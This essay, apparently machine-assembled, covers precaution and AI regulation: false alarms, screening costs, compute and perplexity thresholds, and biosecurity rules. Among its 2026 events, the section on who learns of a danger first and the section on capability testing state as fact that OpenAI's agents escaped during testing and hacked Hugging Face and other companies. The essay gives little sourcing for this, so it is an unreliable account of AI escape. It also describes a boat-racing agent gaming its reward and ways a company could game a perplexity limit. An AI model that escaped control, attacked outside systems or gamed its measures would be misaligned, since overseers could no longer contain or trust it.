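In 2001, the European Environment Agency published 14 case studies of hazards and asked whether governments could have acted sooner. The hazards included asbestos, sulphur dioxide and "mad cow disease", according to an article by the Scientific Alliance on Cambridge Network. In many of these cases, authorities ignored clear early evidence of harm, so they failed to control the hazards more than they failed to recognise them.

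The chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans are a better example of a danger that nobody foresaw. They were popular partly because they seemed safe. In the 1970s, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. A government listing dangerous chemicals in 1950 would not have known to include CFCs for their effect on ozone.

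Governments can also recognise that a technology is dangerous but misunderstand why. A British law of 1865 required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle on the road. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that lawmakers were thinking of horses, which can bolt. An engine was much less likely to get out of its driver's control. The rule kept vehicles at walking pace until Parliament repealed it in 1896.

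AEI uses this story to warn against rushing to regulate AI. But cars did turn out to be very dangerous, and road crashes now kill more than a million people a year. The lawmakers were right to worry about cars but misjudged what the problem would be. Requiring accident reports would have helped them more than requiring the flag, because the reports would have shown how people were getting hurt.

Knowing about a danger early is also of little use if governments can't agree on what to do. Most countries want rules on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Yet Trager recounts that in December 2021, after eight years of talks at the United Nations, governments barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion.

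### How common are false alarms?

Critics of precaution think governments often regulate things that turn out to be harmless. Hansen and Tickner investigated this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in 2013 in the European Environment Agency's second volume of case studies. They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk wasn't real.

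They searched the literature for alleged overreactions and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases, most of which came from a few authors who think governments regulate too much. They checked each case against scientific reviews, preferring those by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. The table gives the totals from their list.

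| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| There was an alarm but no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
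| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

In 1977, American regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it doesn't have this effect in people. Regulators were slow to accept food irradiation, which kills germs, and approved no new uses from the late 1960s until the early 1980s. The other two false alarms concerned natural diseases. In 1971, the Department of Agriculture planned for more corn planting because it expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest, and in 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu.

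The swine flu programme is the most instructive of the four. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford's scientific advisers unanimously supported vaccinating everyone. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme, partly because of reports linking it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the disease and six deaths. The pandemic never came, and the programme cost more than $100 million. The government probably spent about as much again on the lawsuits that followed.

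Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate everyone on the basis of a forecast was defensible, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. But a member of an advisory committee had suggested the cheaper course of making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this. Officials who did consider it privately feared that they would have too little warning and the vaccine would reach people too late, as much of it had in 1957.

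### What the critics say about the count

The finding of only four false alarms in 88 cases first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, a journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). In a sharp reply, *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt to count but objected that their criteria could label even a nonexistent risk as "real". Cox said they had sometimes treated deliberately cautious official assumptions as facts, or a statistical link between a product and a disease as proof that the product caused it.

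The Scientific Alliance is more hostile in its article on Cambridge Network. It calls the agency's report political and complains that the category for uncertain evidence includes genetically modified crops in general. It also wrongly claims that the MMR vaccine is in that category. Hansen and Tickner list the alarm over the vaccine among those that never led to regulation, and report that large studies found no link with autism.

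The 32 uncertain cases matter most because if all of them proved to be false alarms, the total would be 36 out of 88. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

The 88 cases are a collection of complaints, not a random sample of rules, so nobody can use them to calculate how often regulators are wrong, even if every case is classified correctly. Some false alarms also leave no evidence, because when a government stops a technology early, people may never gain the experience that would show it was safe. The review is good evidence that critics have often called warnings false alarms too soon, but weaker evidence for its broader conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between".

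Hansen and Tickner also argue that false alarms tend to do less lasting harm, because regulators can quickly correct them. The delay over food irradiation is a counterexample from their own list. A better argument is that a false alarm does little damage when people have a good alternative. Food companies that couldn't irradiate meat could still improve hygiene, but a patient may be waiting for the only treatment for a disease.

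### How accurate do forecasts have to be?

A rule can be worthwhile even if the government lacks perfect foresight, but screening for rare dangers can produce many false alarms. In a hypothetical example, 5 out of 1,000 projects are dangerous. Officials screen all 1,000, catch 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. They find 4 dangerous projects and flag about 50 harmless ones, so more than 90% of the flagged projects are harmless.

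Now suppose that a different company runs each project, and officials make every company on the list spend $150 million on care. In the earlier example based on Shavell's model, this requirement saved about $1.92 billion at a dangerous company. If a harmless company would have spent $1 million anyway, the rule wastes $149 million there. The savings from one hit therefore cover the waste from up to about 13 false alarms. If officials wrongly flag 5% of the harmless projects, there are about 12 false alarms per hit, and the rule is barely worthwhile. If they wrongly flagged 10%, there would be about 25 per hit, and the rule would do more harm than good.

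A cheaper measure can be worthwhile even with much less accurate screening. Suppose a reporting duty costs each company $2 million and has only a one in ten chance of getting a dangerous company to take the same extra care. It would save an average of $192 million for each dangerous company it applied to, enough to offset the cost of almost 100 false alarms.

Inspections could be even more useful if officials used them to decide which projects should face the expensive rule. Suppose inspectors visit the 54 projects on the original list, at $2 million each, and judge them as accurately as the first screening did. On average, they would correctly identify 3.2 dangerous projects and mistake only 2.5 harmless ones for dangerous.

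| Measure | Harmless projects wrongly flagged at first | Dangerous companies covered | Harmless companies covered | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million of care | 5% | 4 | about 50 | gain of about $0.2 billion |
| $150 million of care | 10% | 4 | about 100 | loss of about $7 billion |
| Reporting only | 10% | 4 | about 100 | gain of about $0.6 billion |
| Inspection, then $150 million of care where inspectors confirm the danger | 5% | 3.2 | 2.5 | gain of about $5.7 billion |

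The last result assumes that inspectors don't repeat the mistakes of the first screening. If the inspectors and the first screening rely on the same wrong theory of what is dangerous, most of the gain disappears. Three theories about flu cycles all pointed to a swine flu pandemic in 1976, and all three misled officials.

A choke point also reduces false alarms because it leaves fewer harmless projects to screen. If only 20 of the 1,000 projects could get a scarce input, and those 20 included all 5 dangerous ones, a 5% error rate would produce less than one false alarm on average.

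The screening also misses one dangerous project in five, which is the main worry for people who want stronger control. If officials could catch all 5 dangerous projects by flagging 20% of the harmless ones, the $150 million rule would have a net loss of about $20 billion, but the reporting duty would still have a net benefit of about $0.55 billion.

Less expensive measures can therefore be justified even when governments are worse at identifying dangers, as long as the measures do some good. Real dangers are also harder to sort than these invented ones. According to a National Academies discussion of chemicals that may cause cancer, a simple division into dangerous and safe is useful for comparing the consequences of errors, but real cases are rarely so clear.

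Trager argues that even a fairly small chance of great harm can justify restricting the spread of a technology until its effects are known, so whether the danger is likely is the wrong question. The arithmetic supports him when the restriction imposes little burden or the harm would be far larger than in the example. It doesn't support burdensome restrictions on everything that might conceivably be dangerous, because most of the burden would then fall on harmless work.

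### Who learns of a danger first?

Officials often have to rely on a technology's developers to tell them that it has become dangerous. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, but did not release it to the public. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, Anthropic gave access to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their software first.

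Sceptics suspected Anthropic was exaggerating. A company may want investors and customers to think its product is extraordinarily powerful, so officials can't just accept what it tells them. The British government's AI Security Institute, which has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023, examined Mythos Preview and found "a step up" over earlier models. But Quinn, writing on the technology site digit.fyi, noted that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

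In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group distinguished finding a software flaw from working out how to exploit it. It combined about 15 tests, most of which measured exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months (plausibly 3 to 13) ahead of the previous trend. Some sceptics had seen little difference from a rival model because they looked at results for an early, weaker version of Mythos. Others had relied on tests that were too easy to show differences between the best models.

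The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so part of the increase may have come from people searching harder. In curl, heavily checked software that programmers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos was better mainly at judging which ones were real and serious.

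Outside experts therefore needed about two months to confirm half of Anthropic's claim, and they still couldn't settle the other half. If the company had released the model widely in April, the answer could have come too late. Limiting access was sensible because Anthropic could easily reverse it if the fears proved excessive. But the decision was the company's, and another developer might have chosen differently.

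Developers don't always notice danger in time, either. In July, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had the best view of what its models were doing, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

### The weaknesses in encryption

Governments faced a harder problem in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies stressed that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newest standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected.

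No official could have put these weaknesses on a list of known dangers, because nobody had publicly identified them. The companies told the US government about them privately and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had published two other cryptographic discoveries made with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use.

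Even with this early warning, officials struggled to explain the danger. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe a week of confusing messages. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive US government systems, called for the move to newer encryption to speed up immediately. The same day, it joined two other government offices in denying that there was an "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

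Secrecy was probably necessary, since publishing the methods could have helped attackers. But it also kept most independent experts from checking the claims, whereas they had been able to check parts of the Mythos evidence. A government in this position needs its own specialists, or outside ones it trusts with the details, because otherwise it has to rely on what the companies tell it.

The companies cooperated in this case. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked their cooperation to commitments they had made in a "White House Accord". A legal duty to report such discoveries would make warnings depend less on a company's goodwill. The duty would have to cover dangers nobody had foreseen when lawmakers wrote it, and companies would still have to recognise what they had found.

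A ban on this kind of testing might have prevented the discovery, but the weaknesses would still exist. The companies argue that finding them early gives defenders time, and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The companies plan to move their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended. How much the warning improves safety depends on whether everyone else can switch before an attacker finds the weaknesses independently.

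## Can governments write rules that fit the danger?

A government that knows a technology is dangerous still has to specify who must do what. Danger is hard to measure, so lawmakers usually base rules on something that tends to accompany it, such as the speed of a car, the name of a virus or the computation used to build an AI model. Opponents of new rules expect these proxies to match the danger poorly, and to get worse as the technology changes.

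### Rules and their proxies

The Institute for Law & AI calls this problem "misspecification" in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, borrowing the word from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for scoring points, which was easier to build into the training. The program scored best by driving in tight circles to collect the same bonuses, while crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire. A law can go wrong in much the same way if people can obey its words and still do what it was meant to prevent.

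In 1991, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described two ways a rule can fail to fit its purpose. An overinclusive rule catches harmless cases, and an underinclusive rule misses harmful ones. The rule "no vehicles in the park", an example the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made famous, can fail in either way. If the purpose is to spare visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is overinclusive because it also bans electric cars. If the purpose is to stop loud music, it is underinclusive because people can still bring portable speakers.

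Schauer didn't think lawmakers should give up on such rules. Some people drive safely at 60 miles an hour and others drive dangerously at 50, but a limit of 55 is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely". Every proxy misses some cases, so its value depends on how many it misses and how much harm that does.

### A law about tape recorders

In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to settle a long dispute over home taping. Record companies thought home taping was illegal, and makers of recording equipment defended it. The Act let people copy music at home but added a royalty to the price of digital recorders. Congress also wanted to stop people from making digital copies of copies.

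Congress expected digital audio tape recorders to become common household machines and wrote detailed rules for "digital audio recording devices". A machine counted as one only if it could copy "digital musical recordings". But the Act's definition of such a recording excluded anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, including music on a hard drive.

Digital tape never caught on, and people began copying music with computers instead. The recording industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, for ignoring the Act. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act didn't apply, because the Rio copied music only from hard drives. The judges followed the definition Congress had written, though they acknowledged that doing so would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could now avoid it by passing the music through a computer first.

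### A weapon that was never "in orbit"

In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". It soon became clear that the Soviets planned to use a gap in this wording. Their Fractional Orbital Bombardment System would send a missile along an orbital path, then bring it down on its target before it had gone all the way round. An object isn't in orbit until it has circled the Earth at least once, so the system didn't break the treaty. The American early-warning system would not have detected such an attack.

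The United States eventually improved its warning system enough to track these missiles. In 1979 the Soviets agreed to a more carefully worded ban that named "fractional orbital missiles."

The treaty's bad wording did less damage than the recording law's, because the treaty still prohibited weapons that stayed overhead permanently. The recording law depended on one product and was almost useless once that product failed. The institute chose its cases to illustrate how rules fail and didn't measure how often they do, so the cases can't show that most rules for new technology fail this way. They are better evidence that a proxy describing only one design is easy to escape, especially for a government or company with a strong reason to look for gaps.

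### Precise rules and vague standards

Lawmakers could avoid proxies by writing a vague standard, such as "take reasonable care". In his 1992 article *Rules versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that the two approaches differ in when somebody works out what the law requires. Legislators or regulators do this for a precise rule before anyone acts, while courts do it for a standard afterwards, case by case. Until a court decides, people have to guess what the standard requires or pay a lawyer to predict it.

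A rule costs more to write than a standard but less to apply. For example, if a rule costs an extra $10 million to research and write but saves $50,000 in legal work per case, it pays for itself after 200 cases. Precise rules therefore suit acts that are frequent and similar, such as driving. For rare or varied acts, a standard is often better, because regulators would otherwise spend a lot of effort writing rules for situations that may never arise.

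Kaplow's argument suggests that an AI law should use both rules and standards. Every company that trains a model needs to know whether the law applies to it, and a numerical threshold makes that easy to check. Only a few companies need to know how to make the most advanced models safe, and their methods change every few months, so a standard makes more sense for those methods. Existing state laws roughly follow this pattern. The laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

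Vague laws can also prohibit far more than they should. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization". Taken literally, this would criminalize sharing a password with a partner or checking social media at work. Before courts narrowed the law, prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or using an employer's network for personal reasons.

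For catastrophic risks, an official or auditor would have to judge whether a company's precautions meet the standard before harm occurs, because a court would judge them too late.

### Counting computation

The main laws on advanced AI cover models based on their training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Training compute has been a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, and very large training runs are hard to hide.

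| Law | Threshold in operations | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report to the federal government |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | The model counts as a "frontier model", though most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |

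The European threshold allows exceptions. A developer can argue that a model above it does not pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can classify a model below it as posing one on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

A developer can estimate training compute from a model's design, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. The largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the European threshold but well below the Californian one.

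An inspector could check the figure against the hardware. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of this capacity. It would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

Lawmakers also have to decide which operations count. The EU includes those used to generate artificial training data. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded.

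By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations. Models above 10²⁶ are much harder to count because the leading companies usually keep these figures secret. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below 10²⁶, including some that advanced what AI could do, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that the largest Claude models may still be above 10²⁶. Even so, California's definition of a frontier model, which uses the 10²⁶ threshold, probably excludes most of Anthropic's recent models.

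### What a compute threshold misses

The main reason is that improved training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation, an effect Epoch AI tries to measure. Suppose new methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only about 10²⁵ in two years, and a law with a fixed threshold would no longer cover it.

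A fixed threshold can also end up covering too many models as computation gets cheaper. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image-recognition model to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 because of better methods and cheaper chips. As prices fall, more companies will be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, including companies whose models are unremarkable by then.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, creates another gap. It passes on much of the large model's ability for far less computation. If a model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and a distilled copy takes another 5 × 10²⁴, the copy might fall below both thresholds. A law could also count the computation used to train the original model, but the copy's developer may have collected the answers from another company's model and not know how much computation that was.

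Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer a question. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws aimed at larger training runs could miss this, because AI companies were making models more capable by letting them "reason" for longer. A model uses about two operations per parameter to produce each token. A model the size of Llama 3.1 that wrote a million tokens of reasoning on one problem would use about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one part in 47 million of its training compute. Even a thousand times as much reasoning would not approach any legal threshold.

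The US government had a similar problem with supercomputers. In the 1990s it restricted their export because other countries might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as one that could perform more than 195 million operations a second. As ordinary computers improved, officials raised this limit six times, and by the end of 2000 it was more than 400 times the 1991 figure. By then people could link cheap, unrestricted computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine would have worked. The government kept using the same measure until 2006.

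### Should the threshold go up or down?

The supercomputer limit only ever needed to be raised, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower the AI threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers' models. In support of the lower threshold, McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the July attack on Hugging Face outside the rules, 凤凰网 reported. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

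David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundredth of the computation used for the leading models. He thinks it would impose costs on smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). This would be a serious problem if computation were the only test, but exempting small companies, as SB 53 does for most of its duties, would remove much of the objection.

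Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If lawmakers are worried about one particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, it should fall, because smaller models will acquire that ability. If they are worried about the unknown abilities of the most advanced models, it should rise, so that the law continues to cover only a few companies. A law meant to address both concerns therefore needs more than one threshold.

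Efficient training also makes computing power less useful as a point of control. backslashN worries that international agreements to monitor large computing centres would fail if dangerous models could be trained without those centres. Chips would still matter for running models and for research, but inspectors would have to monitor a larger number of smaller sites.

### Testing what a model can do

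Regulators could instead use a model's measured abilities. This is closer to the danger and would cover a capable model however little computation it took. But tests quickly stop being useful. Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting their results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and a law that required action above 95% would never have applied to anyone.

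Epoch AI partly avoids this problem by combining many tests into one index, so that new tests can replace old ones. But people still have to choose the tests, and a high overall score doesn't show whether a model can do the few things that could kill people. The tests also have to be difficult enough, and the testers persistent enough, to find what the model can do. The dispute over Mythos Preview showed that even experts can underestimate a model by using easy tests.

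A bigger weakness of tests is that they come later. Developers can estimate computation before they train a model, but they can't test the model until it is at least partly trained. By then somebody might steal it, or it might escape, as OpenAI's agents did during testing. Tests are therefore more useful for deciding whether a company may release a model than for deciding who must take precautions while training one.

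### Regulating the company

Another option is to base the law on the developer's size or spending, an approach called entity-based regulation. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for it in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Such a law can cover everything a company does, including its security and its use of unreleased models. It also doesn't need rewriting whenever researchers invent a new way to train AI.

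A company's size is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. Revenue, which California uses, would miss a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has nothing to sell. Spending on AI research is a better measure because it comes before the product. It would still miss a small team with an efficient method or a stolen model, and it might catch a large company that spends heavily on something harmless, such as better film recommendations.

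Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as another possible threshold. It works well for harms that grow with use, but poorly for accidents inside a laboratory, where a model may have no outside users.

### Defining the harm itself

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition is much closer to the law's purpose than a count of operations, but a company can't use it to determine in advance whether the law applies, because nobody can measure a disaster that hasn't happened. The law therefore has to use computation and revenue to identify the companies, and uses the definition of harm to specify which risks to plan for.

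Even this definition has gaps. If criminals used a model to commit 1,000 frauds that cost $5 million each, the total loss would be $5 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold. That may be sensible for a law about catastrophes, since police and courts already deal with fraud. The company must also predict whether its model would "materially contribute" to a disaster, and two honest companies could disagree about that even with the same evidence.

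### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested a new proxy, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI companies should use it to compare their models. He thinks better prediction is the best sign of progress because modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a huge amount of text. Engineers measure perplexity after this first stage of training, called pretraining, and before reinforcement learning.

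At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If a text has *T* tokens and the model gave probability *pₜ* to the token that actually appeared at step *t*, its score is

−(1/*T*) × (log *p₁* + log *p₂* + … + log *p_T*)

This score is the logarithm of perplexity, and engineers also call it pretraining loss. Lower scores are better. With the usual natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means the model's predictions are on average about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

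OpenAI's scores have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to less than 0.8 for its newest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). As the scores fell, the models learned to hold fluent conversations, then reached expert level in cybersecurity, and later solved open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass it until they can understand and monitor AI better.

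On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

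Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to do things such as write code and solve science problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's further objections that a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings safety problems of its own, and that companies could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

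### How well does perplexity track ability?

The evidence supports Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If companies had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, they could have made nearly all of the progress between those two models without breaking it.

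Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit would slow development. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so a year's improvement would take about 23 months. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies, which might put far more effort into other methods if they couldn't improve pretraining.

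Companies are also hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its scores look lower. For example, two models that predict a passage equally well might each have a total score of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their scores per token are 0.77 and 0.59. An auditor could fix this by testing every model on the same text and dividing each total score by the number of letters instead of tokens.

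Deliberate cheating is harder to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so one Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite. The limit applies only to scores that are too low, so this model would pass. Auditors would notice this trick, but a company could find subtler ones. For example, it might train its model to predict several tokens at once, and it wouldn't be clear whether that was cheating or just a new method.

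Better training methods that companies had discovered but couldn't yet use would also be dangerous, because AI could improve very quickly if somebody stole them or a company abandoned the agreement. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to limit research into new pretraining methods too, which would be a substantial restriction.

They nevertheless support the proposal as a first step, because companies could improve the standard over time and even a temporary delay would be useful. Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity captures gains from more efficient pretraining. But OpenAI wants to use it to decide when companies must stop, so a poor proxy would have more serious consequences than if it only decided who has to file a report.

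### Stating the purpose

The institute recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text and tell courts to interpret the rest in light of it. This helps when the wording is ambiguous. It might also remind officials that their job is to reduce danger, not just count operations.

A purpose clause is less useful when a law's words are clear but wrong. Congress had explained in a Senate report that it wanted to stop people from making digital copies of copies, but the judges in the Rio case still followed the definition. A purpose clause in the Act itself would have carried more weight, though a court might still hesitate to punish a company for something the definition plainly allowed. The institute admits that there is little evidence about how well purpose clauses work.

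### Letting officials update the rule

Legislatures are slow, so they can let an agency change the threshold. The European Commission has this power under the AI Act. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature must pass for them to take effect.

Export controls on AI chips show that agencies can move fairly fast. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia modified its chips to stay just within the limits and kept selling them in China. In October 2023 the department restricted the modified chips too, and skipped the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said of any future redesign, "I'm going to control it the very next day", though the first correction had taken a year.

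Updating a number doesn't help if the measure has stopped working, as happened with the supercomputer limits. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want governments to be able to replace the measure too. Officials could learn from regular reviews when this is necessary, although American agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. Updating rules resolves much of the complaint that they grow out of date, but it also gives officials more power. And companies can't plan far ahead if the threshold may change next month.

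### A cheap filter before a closer look

Lawmakers can also rely less on the proxy. As in the earlier example of screening followed by inspection, they can set a low threshold that triggers only a report or a short test, and reserve heavier duties for the models that still look dangerous afterward.

Governments could also combine several proxies. Suppose that a computation threshold and a standard capability test each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

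| The law covers a model if it exceeds | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| The compute threshold | 20% | 5% |
| Either threshold | 4% | about 10% |
| Both thresholds | 36% | 0.25% |

When a reporting duty costs companies little, it makes sense to cover models that exceed either threshold, because missing a dangerous model is worse than requiring an unnecessary report. When a duty is expensive, it may be better to cover only models that exceed both. Most of California's duties apply only when both computation and revenue are high, which protects small companies but leaves more of the danger uncovered.

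In practice, different filters would often fail on the same cases. A small laboratory with a very efficient method, for example, could fall below the thresholds for both computation and revenue. Filters therefore only partly correct the poor fit between rules and danger, and they help least with the surprising cases that worry supporters of stronger control.

A duty to report dangerous discoveries, like the one that would have covered the encryption weaknesses, could catch some of those cases if it applied to developers of every size. It would need no proxy for danger. Its wording would have to be vague, but Kaplow's analysis favours a vague standard when cases are rare and unlike one another, as such discoveries are likely to be.

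## Rules for dangerous biology: lists, definitions and screening

American officials have been writing rules for dangerous biology for more than twenty years, and have tried several ways of identifying what is dangerous. Some rules list the organisms that laboratories must guard. Others describe risky kinds of experiment, whatever the organism. Under a third approach, which is still largely voluntary, companies that make synthetic DNA check each order before they fill it.

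### A list of organisms

In 2002, a few months after the anthrax letters, Congress required anyone who holds certain pathogens or toxins to register with the government. The list includes the Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and ricin, as well as threats to farming such as foot-and-mouth disease. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture enforce the rules through the Federal Select Agent Program.

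Unusually, these rules apply to private laboratories as well as public ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no overarching federal law covers laboratory safety, and that federal policy mostly leaves out privately funded research except where this program applies.

Officials review the list every two years. For agricultural agents, they consider how much damage an agent would do to animals, plants and trade, how virulent it is, how it spreads, whether treatments or vaccines exist, and anything else they think relevant. The Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) published its latest changes to the list in December 2024, in *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024).

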